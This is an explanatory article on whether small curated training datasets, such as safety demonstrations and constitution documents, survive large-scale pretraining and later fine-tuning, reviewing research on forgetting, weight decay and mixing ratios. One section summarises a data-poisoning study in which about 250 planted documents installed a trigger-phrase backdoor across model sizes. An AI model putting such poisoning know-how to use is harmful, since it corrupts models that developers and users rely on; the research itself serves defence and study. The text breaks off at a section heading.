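# What Survives of Small Curated Datasets After Massive Pretraining and Later Fine-Tuning

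## What does it mean for a small dataset to survive training?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages, and the first, by far the largest, uses trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. Later, shorter stages turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, writes programs and declines some requests. Developers also add small datasets, written or selected with care, to give the model a particular value, belief or habit. Examples include demonstrations of safe refusals, documents that describe the character the assistant should have, and stories in which an AI system accepts correction. These datasets make up a tiny share of the training data, and a great deal of unrelated training usually follows them. Anyone who relies on such a dataset has reason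 to care whether any of it survives in the finished model, and the answer depends a good deal on what "survives" means.

### The stages and their sizes

In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) after each batch of text from a vast corpus, so that the tokens that actually came next become slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives but does not reliably act as an assistant. Midtraining uses the same objective on more selected data, with more mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. Developers usually mix in some data from the earlier stage to limit forgetting, a practice called replay. Many then train on very long documents.

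Post-training is everything after that. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, which are scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Few developers publish how much data they use at every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports these amounts for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. The table gives the figures for the 32-billion-weight version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

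| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected text, mathematics, code, some instructions | 100 billion tokens, in each of two parallel runs that the developers then merged |
| Long-context extension | Long documents and midtraining data | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations with written-out reasoning | 45.2 billion tokens |
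| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems and chat requests with a scoring rule | about 105,000 prompts |

So the stage that does most to make the model an assistant uses less than one percent as many tokens as pretraining. In larger models the share is even smaller. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights that was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens (15 trillion chosen for breadth, then 5 trillion chosen for quality). Long-context training used 33 billion tokens, and supervised fine-tuning used about 70 billion. The amount of midtraining varies a lot. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), Singhal, Jennings and colleagues used 280 billion tokens for one NVIDIA model and 500 billion for a smaller one, a fifth of it replay.

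The boundaries between stages are also blurry. The Olmo developers put instructions and reasoning traces into midtraining to prepare for post-training, and NVIDIA includes conversation-style data in pretraining. A modern model may also go through more stages than the table lists. The larger model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) started from an existing base model. It then went through 1 trillion tokens of distillation (training to match a larger model's predictions), 100 billion aimed mainly at Indian languages, 35 billion of long-context training, 65.4 billion of midtraining on software engineering, and 9 billion to repair long-context skills that the midtraining had damaged. A document from the original pretraining corpus would have been followed by about 1.2 trillion tokens of further training before the first SFT example.

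Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, describe training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the weights the previous phase left. Post-training has no direct access to the midtraining data. An early dataset can therefore affect the finished model only through the weights passed on to later phases, unless the developer trains on the data again.

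Token counts are only a rough measure of how much a training stage changes a model's weights. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, also differs between stages. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, it peaks at 0.0006 in pretraining and at 0.00000007 in preference training. Developers also exclude parts of some texts from the learning signal. For example, in recordings of AI agents at work, Singhal and colleagues train on the assistant's turns but not on the replies from the tools it called.

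### How small is small?

Safety demonstrations are the most familiar kind of small curated dataset. They pair a request, often a harmful or borderline one, with the response the developer wants. In the SFT data for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, about 86,000 of 2.25 million prompts, or 3.8%, come from safety collections. The preference data include nearly 12,000 safety prompts among 200,000. The reinforcement learning data, which come last, have no listed safety category and cover instruction-following, mathematics, coding and general chat. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used about 135,000 safety samples, 45,000 of them in English and the rest translations into six languages. These datasets are large by the standards of this subject. Olmo's SFT data, for example, include only 290 prompts about the model's own identity, or about one in 7,800.

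A constitution document sets out the values and character a developer wants a model to have. The best-known example is the one Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it "plays a crucial role in our training process" and refer to strengthening Claude's character through "training on documents like this one". The software developer Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it is more than 35,000 tokens long.

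Rare value examples are texts that show an AI system acting on a value that ordinary text seldom illustrates. Human writing includes many honest people and rebellious robots, but far fewer AI systems that notice a flaw in their own training and help their developers fix it. A developer who wants a model to behave this way probably has to write the examples or have another model write them.

Now suppose that a developer adds 10 million tokens of such material to a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion. That total is realistic, since the open models Apertus and K2-V2 both reached 15 trillion and Nemotron 3 Ultra exceeded it. The added material makes up about 0.00007% of the corpus, or one token in every 1.5 million. The larger Olmo 3 model processes about 8 million tokens per weight update, and at that batch size, 15 trillion tokens take nearly 1.9 million updates. If the small dataset consists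 of 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, spread evenly, one document appears about every 190 updates, among some 8 million tokens on other subjects.

Ten million tokens is still a lot of writing, about 285 times the length of Claude's constitution. The dataset could be one such document in 285 copies and rewordings, or 10,000 separate stories that the model sees once each. Each time the model trains on a text, or on a rewording of the same content, counts as one exposure. The mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that comes from the dataset, depends heavily on which training stage the developer adds the dataset to. Ten million tokens would be 0.01% of a 100-billion-token midtraining run, but about 0.3% of the 3.4 billion SFT tokens that Ettinger and colleagues used for a smaller Olmo 3 model that answers without written-out reasoning. That last share is more than 4,000 times the share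 in pretraining.

### Four senses of survival

In the narrowest sense, a dataset survives if the model can recite it, reproducing the wording of a text when given its opening or asked for it. Claude's constitution is an example. Willison recounts that late in 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. The text was not in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and Askell confirmed that it had been part of Claude's training.

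Recall is a weaker test than verbatim reproduction. A model passes it if it can state the facts from a text in other words and in answer to questions that don't appear in the text, even if it can't reproduce a single sentence. Behaviour needs a separate test, which is what the model does in a situation where the value applies and nobody mentions it. The situation should preferably be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples in the dataset. A model that can recite a constitution doesn't necessarily follow it, and Askell and colleagues themselves warn that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

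The remaining sense, and the least obvious, is that a dataset can change what a model learns from later training. Two models that give the same answers now may still learn different things from the same fine-tuning examples, because they start from different weights. A model's answers before fine-tuning may not show this effect.

An invented example may help distinguish the four. A developer adds several thousand documents about a "Harbour rule" to midtraining. Under the rule, an assistant that finds a mistake in its own earlier work reports it before doing anything else. Nearly all the documents concern bookkeeping. The developer then runs ordinary post-training, which doesn't mention the rule, and examines the finished model.

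When asked for the opening paragraph of the main document, the model writes a plausible paragraph that appears nowhere in the dataset, so recitation has been lost. It correctly states what the Harbour rule requires, so recall has survived. But when it is given a set of accounts containing one of its own earlier mistakes, it corrects the entry without mentioning it, so the behaviour the dataset was meant to teach has also been lost, at least in this test. A developer could therefore judge the dataset a success or a waste depending on whether they looked only at the question about the rule or only at the accounts.

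Then the developer fine-tunes the model on 200 demonstrations of coding assistants admitting their bugs, and does the same to a second model that never saw the Harbour documents. Both models now report their bugs, but only the first also begins to report its mistakes in bookkeeping and medical summaries. The documents had an effect that no earlier question or task had revealed, which was to change how broadly the model generalized from later training. It is just as possible for a model to report its errors reliably but be unable to state the Harbour rule.

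### Persistence as a comparison

The last step of that example needed a second model. So, strictly, does every claim that a dataset's effect has survived. Persistence, as the word is used from here on, is a difference between a model trained with a dataset and a matched control that remains after identical further training. The control starts from the same weights and gets the same number of tokens, but ordinary text takes the place of the curated set. Both models then go through the same later stages. If *m* is some measurement, such as the percentage of test cases in which a model reports its own mistake, then

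persistence = *m*(model with the dataset, after later training) − *m*(control, after later training).

It also helps to measure the same difference before the later training. Suppose that right after midtraining the Harbour model reports 60% of its mistakes and the control reports 10%, a gap of 50 points. After post-training, the figures are 85% and 80%. Both models now report mistakes more often, but the gap has shrunk to 5 points because they learned much the same behaviour in post-training. In another invented example, both models start at 10% and end at 85% and 50%, so the dataset has no visible effect until after the later training. If both models reached 100%, the gap would be zero whatever effect the documents had, so the test has to be hard enough to leave room for a difference. A single pair of measurements also doesn't show how fast the effect changes. That requires a forgetting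 curve, which plots the effect as training on other data continues.

The choice of control determines what a comparison measures. Singhal and colleagues compare a midtrained model with its starting checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) after identical SFT. This suits a developer who wants to know whether the whole midtraining stage is worth having, but the midtrained model has also had more training. For one ingredient, the recordings of agents at work, they use a tighter control by comparing two midtraining runs of equal length, one with the recordings and one without. Liu and colleagues train their control on the same number of tokens of ordinary web text and keep everything else the same, which is close to the definition above.

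"Identical further training" is harder to define for reinforcement learning than for SFT. In SFT, both models can train on exactly the same tokens. In reinforcement learning, each model learns from answers it wrote itself, so the texts can differ even when the prompts, scoring rule and settings match. The dataset may then act partly by changing what the model later trains on, which counts as part of its total effect. Repeating the comparison with different random seeds helps separate this effect from chance differences between runs.

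Without a control, it is hard to tell what caused a behaviour, because the same behaviour can have many sources. For example, NVIDIA put questions about moral scenarios into Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data, 135,000 safety samples into SFT, and safety tasks into reinforcement learning. Any of these might explain a refusal from the model, as might ordinary web text in which people decline to help with crimes. Models' statements about themselves are no easier to trace. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on how far such statements can serve as evidence, counts the same self-descriptive phrases in pretraining corpora and in post-training mixtures. Even finding a phrase in the training data is weak evidence of its effect. The paper's counts for one preference dataset cover both the answers that training favours and the ones it disfavours, so they show that a phrase was present but not whether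 training encouraged or discouraged it.

The absence of a behaviour also doesn't show that the dataset had no lasting effect. The model may still recall the facts, or may relearn the behaviour faster than a control model would learn it.

There is less evidence than one would like because controls are expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. Pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 of those days. A matched control for a dataset placed at the start of pretraining would cost most of that again, for a model nobody intends to release. Researchers therefore tend to use small models, add the dataset late so that there is less training to repeat, or replace the control run with a calculated estimate of the dataset's influence.

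## How fast does a model forget a text it has seen?

How well a language model predicts a text is easy to measure, so matched controls are easy to use here. The usual measure is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. Lower loss means better prediction. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, giving the model an advantage over a control that never saw the text. In most research on pretraining, forgetting means that this advantage shrinks as both models train on other data.

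### One text, one exposure

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments inside a single pretraining run. They retrained OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights, for 100,000 updates on 210 billion tokens. Their control started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order, apart from the experiments. In one experiment, they replaced nine whole batches, each about 2 million tokens, with batches that the control never saw. The loss on a new batch dropped sharply, reached its lowest point about 25 updates later, and then climbed slowly back to the control's level. The delay probably comes from the optimizer's momentum, which averages gradients from recent batches into each update, so a batch keeps changing the weights for a little while after the model has processed it.

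Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how fast the advantage fades. They repeated the same model's 50-billion-token midtraining with 7,814 documents inserted, mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They paired each document with another from the same kind of source, of similar length and difficulty, and chose at random which of the two to insert. The control was the Allen Institute's already released model, which had trained on the same sequence without the insertions. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and the inserted one appeared once.

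A document kept 68% of its peak effect on the loss after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Each update covered about 2.1 million tokens, so the 19% is for a document the model saw 25 to 34 billion tokens earlier. The true percentages are lower because the saved checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart and missed the top of the peak.

Measuring only the finished model would miss nearly all of this forgetting, because a document from the start of midtraining had about the same effect at the end as one from near the finish. The learning rate fell steadily to zero over the run. Documents from the first 4,000 updates, when the learning rate was high, had an effect that peaked at 0.0843 nats per token (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and 21% of it survived. Documents from after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.0217, and 82% survived.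 In both cases, about 0.018 nats per token remained, which makes each token of the document roughly 2% more probable. The lower peak and higher survival rate happened to cancel out under this learning-rate schedule, and Banaei and colleagues warn against expecting the same from another.

Forgetting is fastest at the beginning. *FOREVER* (2026), a paper about fine-tuning a model on one task after another, reports that a 0.6-billion-weight model forgot about seven times faster early on than later. How far pretraining has progressed seems to matter much less. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 100-million-weight model on 500 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate. At checkpoints from 20 billion tokens onward, they compared its loss on training text of different ages with its loss on unseen text. The model's advantage on training text was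 largest for text seen about 0.15 billion tokens earlier and fell mostly between 1 and 5 billion tokens. The curves from all the checkpoints overlapped.

### Test questions, up to 144 exposures

A small difference in loss may not change anything a user would notice. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether models answered questions correctly. They were studying contamination, the leakage of test questions into training data, which can inflate a model's scores. They trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion weights from scratch and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, with the right answers, at random positions in the training data. Each inserted question appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, and another 10,000 questions were withheld. They measured retention as the gap in accuracy between the inserted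 and withheld questions.

They counted training length in Chinchillas. The name comes from a model described in 2022 by Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that a fixed computing budget produces the best model with about 20 training tokens per weight. One Chinchilla is that number of tokens for a model of a given size, or about 2.5 billion for a model with 124 million weights. A model's Chinchilla multiple is its number of training tokens divided by one Chinchilla for its size.

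When the questions were spread throughout training, larger models retained more. After 7 billion tokens, four exposures raised the smallest model's score by 5 percentage points and the largest model's by 20. Training on more data reduced retention. For the smallest model, 12 exposures raised the score by 18 points at 2 Chinchillas, but at 15 Chinchillas the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

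To test whether forgetting was responsible, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the questions between the first and second Chinchilla of a training run with the smallest model, then trained it only on clean data. One Chinchilla later, every group of inserted questions still had an advantage. After five, no group did, not even the questions the model had seen 144 times.

The researchers also took a larger, partly trained model, a checkpoint of the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo-7B with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it on four benchmarks, four times each. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then continued ordinary pretraining for 25,000 updates, 13% of those left in the original run, and 87% of the gain disappeared. On two of the benchmarks the model was no longer measurably better than before it trained on them, and on the other two it kept about 2 points of the gain. The 1-billion-weight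 version forgot faster. When the researchers stretched its forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' sizes, it closely matched the larger model's curve, which means the larger model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the contamination study as another of their ten experiments. Most, but perhaps not all, of the effect faded again. Questions that the model had seen 144 times between the first and second Chinchilla still had a statistically significant advantage after five more Chinchillas of training. Oddly, questions seen only 4 times did too, but the groups in between did not. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start. When the questions were spread over the whole run of 7 Chinchillas, 4 exposures added about 1 point by the end and 144 added 19.

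| Study | Model size (weights) | Exposures | Training afterwards | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | 100 million | 1 | 1 to 5 billion tokens (0.5 to 2.5 Chinchillas) | Little of the loss advantage |
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million | 4 to 144 | about 12 billion tokens (5 Chinchillas) | No gap in accuracy |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 1 | 25 to 34 billion tokens (about 1 Chinchilla) | 19% of the peak loss advantage |
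| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 1.5 billion | 144 | about 150 billion tokens (5 Chinchillas) | A statistically significant advantage |
| Bordt and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 4 | roughly 100 billion tokens (under 1 Chinchilla) | 13% of the accuracy gain |

These studies measure different things and use different learning rates, so the rows are only loosely comparable. Still, they suggest that a handful of exposures loses most of its effect within a Chinchilla or two. Nobody has run the experiment at the scale of Meta's Llama 3 models, but if the pattern held at any size, the largest models would have the least time to forget. Llama 3's roughly 15 trillion training tokens are more than 10 Chinchillas for the 70-billion-weight version but less than 2 for the 405-billion-weight one.

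### Why new data matters

Older studies disagreed about whether models ever forget a text completely. According to Bordt and colleagues, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) found that forgetting could be exponentially slow and levelled off at a stable baseline, while Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that models do forget examples over time. Many of the earlier experiments trained on the same dataset repeatedly. To test whether this explained the disagreement, Bordt and colleagues reran their experiment, changing only what the model saw after the second Chinchilla. It cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead of receiving new text. Forgetting was then incomplete, and the model kept a lasting advantage on the inserted questions.

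One likely reason is that forgetting is partly overwriting. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces how the open Pythia models store and lose passages that occur many times in their training data. Updates from other training text oppose the updates that store a passage, which helps explain why the models need so many repetitions to memorize it. A small set of texts that the model already predicts well presumably produces weaker gradients, and so overwrites less than a continuing supply of new text.

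### Weight decay

Some forgetting would happen even if no later text pulled against the earlier one. Developers usually train language models with an optimizer called AdamW, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, a procedure called weight decay. Let θ(*t*) be the weights after update *t*, γ(*t*) the learning rate, λ the decay setting, and *g*(*t*) the gradient after AdamW has averaged and rescaled it. Then

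θ(*t*) = (1 − γ(*t*)λ) θ(*t*−1) − γ(*t*) *g*(*t*).

Each update therefore multiplies everything already in the weights by 1 − γλ and then adds something new. Whatever the model learned at update *s* goes through this multiplication at every later update. By update *T*, the fraction left is

*W*(*s*,*T*) = (1 − γ(*s*+1)λ) × (1 − γ(*s*+2)λ) × … × (1 − γ(*T*)λ).

Bordt and colleagues call this product the cumulative weight decay. Applying the first equation repeatedly gives the final weights as a weighted sum of everything that went into them:

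θ(*T*) = *W*(0,*T*) θ(0) − Σ *W*(*t*,*T*) γ(*t*) *g*(*t*), summed over all updates *t* from 1 to *T*.

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, both ordinary values, each update multiplies the existing weights by 0.99997. Half of an update's direct contribution is left after ln 2 / 0.00003, or about 23,100 updates, and 1% is left after ln 100 / 0.00003, or about 153,500. At 8 million tokens per update, as in the larger Olmo 3 model, those counts equal about 185 billion and 1.2 trillion tokens. In a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens, an update would lose half its direct contribution in little more than 1% of the run.

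Weight decay slows as the learning rate falls. At the peak rate Ettinger and colleagues used for preference training, 0.00000007, the same decay setting would need about 99 million updates to halve a weight. Forgetting in such a stage must come almost entirely from the new gradients.

In *Learning to Forget*, Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) describe weight decay as a memory with a horizon of about one divided by the decay per update, which would be about 33,000 updates in the example. They point out that a single rate treats all weights alike, even though some store stable knowledge and others track things that change quickly. They did not test language models, but in a small simulated task they used a separate, learned decay rate for each weight in the network's last layer. The weights behind stable outputs ended up with slower decay, and the error fell to about half of AdamW's.

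Weight decay speeds up forgetting but isn't required for it. Bordt and colleagues continued training their contaminated 124-million-parameter model with four different decay settings. Stronger decay made it forget much faster. The plot of the decline covers 120 updates for the strongest setting and 62,500 for the weakest. In every case, the model forgot the questions faster than the product *W* shrank. With decay switched off, it still forgot, only somewhat more slowly, and the questions it had seen 144 times kept some advantage after five Chinchillas.

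From this they proposed the rule of thumb that a model forgets examples at least as fast as *W* shrinks. *W* depends only on the learning-rate schedule and the decay setting, so anyone who can look up or guess these can apply the rule to a model too expensive to retrain. For OLMo-7B, the direct contribution of the first 40% of training shrinks to practically zero by the end. For Llama 3 405B, assuming a decay setting of 0.1, the same is true of the first 10%. Bordt and colleagues conclude that these models have probably forgotten the data from those periods, but they call the analysis heuristic.

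*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) uses a related calculation to predict how well a finished model fits its training data, depending on when it saw them. It multiplies the surviving fraction *W*(*s*,*T*) by γ(*s*)λ, so that updates made at a high learning rate count for more. The same two factors, the share that survives and the size of the initial effect, happened to cancel in Banaei and colleagues' midtraining run. The prediction also needs a correction for how far training had progressed, so the decay formula alone does not capture the whole curve.

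### How early data can outlast its own updates

An update's direct contribution can vanish while its effects remain, because every later gradient depends on the weights at that moment. Suppose that a model and its control differ in a single batch, at update *s*, and train on identical data afterwards. Writing *g*′ for the control's gradients, the difference between their final weights is

− *W*(*s*,*T*) γ(*s*) [*g*(*s*) − *g*′(*s*)] − Σ *W*(*t*,*T*) γ(*t*) [*g*(*t*) − *g*′(*t*)], summed over *t* from *s*+1 to *T*.

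The term before the sum is the batch's direct contribution, which weight decay steadily shrinks. The sum adds up the indirect effects, which are the differences in what the two models learn from the same later text. If training on later text counteracts what the batch taught, the sum cancels part of the direct contribution, and the model forgets faster than it would from weight decay alone. Bordt and colleagues observed this for test questions. But if later learning builds on what the batch taught, the sum can keep growing after the direct contribution is gone.

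A model can keep knowledge after losing the updates that first taught it. It learns much of basic grammar early, for example, and by the end of a long run weight decay has removed those first updates almost entirely. The model still writes grammatical sentences because nearly every later text taught it grammar again. This does not count as persistence, because a control model that missed one early batch would learn grammar just as well. An early batch persists only if it changes how the model learns from later text, as the invented Harbour documents did.

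Whether this happens with small datasets is a separate question from how fast *W* shrinks. The estimates for OLMo-7B and Llama 3 405B cover only direct contributions. The experiments that support them tested models on the same questions they had seen, so they could not have detected a change in how the models learned other things.

### Does spacing the repetitions help?

Bordt and colleagues also examined whether the timing of repeated exposures matters. They pooled the runs in which questions appeared at random positions and sorted the questions by the average position of their copies. Questions that appeared mostly early in training had the smallest advantage, as expected if models forget over time. But questions whose copies were spread most evenly over training had the largest advantage, ahead of those that appeared mostly late. Psychologists have found a similar spacing effect in human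 learning.

An experiment by Zuo and colleagues suggests that spacing could help because a model has little left to learn from a text until it has partly forgotten it. They repeatedly trained a 100-million-weight model on the same 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, with varying amounts of web text in between. When each text recurred every 0.85 billion tokens, accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes and then fell. With an interval of 0.95 billion tokens, it peaked after about 125 passes, and with 1.6 billion, after about 175. Increasing the interval to 3.2 billion brought no further benefit. In a related experiment, repeated text lowered the loss as quickly as new text once the interval was long enough.

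Adding 6% web text to the mathematics helped far more than the slightly longer spacing between repetitions could explain, so variety must matter too. *When to Review* (2026), a paper on continued pretraining, uses the model's own forgetting to schedule repetition. In its experiments, repeating the examples a model currently handled poorly recovered old knowledge that ordinary continued training lost.

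Other evidence suggests that models retain recent data better than data spread evenly through training. Bordt and Pawelczyk added random noise to the numerical vectors that represent the tokens in some of their training text, and later tested whether the model's gradients still lined up with the noise. The later in training the model had seen the noise, the easier it was to detect.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied when models saw particular texts during training. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, some up to 256 times. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. When they all came in the last quarter, the final model had memorized more than one that saw the copies spread over the whole run.

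This may not contradict the spacing result, because the last quarter of the run was still 25 billion tokens long, so the copies were both recent and well spaced. Bordt and colleagues compared groups of questions whose copies had been placed by chance, pooled over several runs. Wei and colleagues' result is stronger evidence on late versus even placement, but it doesn't show whether spacing helps among texts that are equally recent.

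### Do values fade like test questions?

None of these experiments trained a value into a model. Bordt and colleagues tested models on exactly the text they had trained on, and they caution against extending the results to other kinds of data. A value might fade faster or more slowly than a test question.

Part of what a model learns from a document is tied to its particular form. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as text taken from the authors' source files, then tested the model on the same papers as text extracted from PDFs. The effect of insertion was only about a third as large as when the model was tested on the source-file text. The insertions also affected how well the model predicted documents it had never seen. Most of the inserted documents were arXiv papers, and the model's predictions on other arXiv papers improved by 0.0421 nats per token over the control. Inserting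 a paper improved predictions on it by only another 0.0232.

Banaei and colleagues subtract the partner's gain from each document's gain to isolate what the model learned from that document. Their forgetting curves therefore leave out whatever the model learned from what the documents have in common. This omission matters when applying the curves to values, because a developer who writes thousands of stories about honest assistants cares mainly about that common part and hardly at all about the wording of any one story. The common part could well fade at a different speed.

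In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang et al., 2024), models learned facts from texts about invented but realistic subjects, then began to forget them. Other studies have found the same pattern. Bordt and Pawelczyk took four of these texts and had another model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 updates, an algorithm measured the probability the model gave to correct answers about the texts, then adjusted how many paraphrases to add to the training data that followed. It inserted roughly 100,000 to 800,000 tokens per 1,000 updates throughout training, 26 million in total. The target probability rose steadily, so some of these tokens were needed for new learning and not only to offset forgetting. The finished model answered 25% of the questions correctly.

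Rewording can also change what a model retains. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. At high repetition, their 8-billion-weight model could supply a person's details from the name alone better after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. Developers want something similar from documents about a value, which should affect how a model acts in situations that none of the documents describes. But Wei and colleagues did not test how well the model retained the paraphrased facts through a long stretch of later training.

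The content of later training data probably matters more for whether a model retains a value than for whether it remembers a test question. Few web pages bear on the answer to a particular multiple-choice question, but many show people being honest or dishonest, so ordinary text may keep reinforcing a model's tendency to admit mistakes. Ordinary text would do less to reinforce a value it rarely shows, such as an AI system's willingness to accept correction.

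## Does the number of examples matter, or their share of the data?

When a developer doubles a pretraining corpus and leaves a small curated dataset unchanged, the dataset's share of the data halves. The developer can ignore this if only the number of examples matters, but if the share matters, the dataset has to grow with the corpus, which would make rare value examples very expensive in a 15-trillion-token run. Two papers from 2025 seem to give opposite answers.

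### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. They tried to make models produce meaningless text after a particular trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens for its size, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that many tokens. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

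The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is high for text that is hard to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference to the attack.

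Souly and colleagues then resumed pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many the model had seen. However, when many planted examples fell in the same batch, the model needed more of them, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate weight updates. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on success.

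### Nothing learned after 3,000 exposures

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied facts instead in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into web text, varying the wording each time a biography appeared. A model passed the test if it completed a sentence about a person with exactly the right detail.

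Researchers trained a model with 70 million weights for 32 billion tokens on a mixture that included 320,000 biographies. Accuracy was 0.4% when biographies made up 10 to 20% of the tokens, and 0.8% when they made up 25%. It then rose quickly, to 7% at a 30% share, 40% at a 40% share, and 58% at a 45% share. A model with 410 million weights and four times as many biographies had a sharper threshold, with accuracy near zero at a 30% share and about 80% at a 40% share.

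Gu and colleagues tested whether the model failed at low ratios because it hadn't seen each biography often enough. They kept the ratio at 20% and extended the small model's training to 512 billion tokens. Accuracy stayed near zero, even though the model had by then seen each biography about 3,000 times.

They also measured how much training the model needed to reach a given accuracy. At ratios above 40%, halving the ratio roughly doubled the training needed, so what mattered was the number of exposures, which stayed about the same. Below 40%, the share itself mattered, because the required training grew exponentially or even faster as the ratio fell.

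### Why a model can leave a dataset unlearned

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to the limited amount of information a model can store. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li's (2024) estimate of about two bits per weight. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also finds that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. At two bits per weight, a 70-million-weight model could hold about 140 million bits. If the five details in a biography take roughly 50 bits, all 320,000 biographies would need only 16 million. They would fit, but the model also has to predict web text, and training favors whatever lowers the total loss.

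This makes training resemble the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable goods. The goods are bits of information, and a bit's value is how much it lowers the average loss on the whole mixture. Let *r* be the mixing ratio, *p* the frequency of each fact within the biographies, and *M* the model's capacity.

Each bit used to store biographies lowers the total loss by *r* × *p*. This reduction is the same for every bit because the facts are unrelated and equally frequent, so storing one doesn't change how useful the next one is.

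The first bits a model uses for web text lower the loss a lot, because they capture common words and grammar, and later bits lower it less. Suppose the best achievable loss on web text follows the usual power law, *C* + *A* × *M*^(−α), where *C*, *A* and α are constants. Then one more bit lowers the total loss by (1 − *r*) × α × *A* × *M*^(−α−1), which shrinks as *M* grows.

An ideal learner would therefore spend everything on web text until the two values were equal:

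(1 − *r*) × α × *A* × *M*^(−α−1) = *r* × *p*.

A model too small to reach this point learns no biographies. In a larger model, each additional bit of capacity goes to biographies until the model has learned them all, and then to web text again. Longer training doesn't help, because it changes neither side of the equation.

When *r* is small, solving for the critical ratio gives

*r*(critical) ∝ 1 / (*p* × *M*^(α+1)).

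The product *r* × *p* is the frequency of a single fact in the whole mixture, so the minimum frequency needed to learn a fact is proportional to 1 / *M*^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this by training models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies that appeared at widely different frequencies. They measured an exponent of 1.152, compared with a prediction of 1.283 based on α = 0.283 from a separate fit of the loss on web text. At the measured exponent, a model with ten times as many weights can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

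The argument assumes a perfect learner with unlimited training, and no real model meets that assumption. It still predicted the exponent fairly well from a measurement unrelated to biographies.

### Fewer facts, or shorter ones

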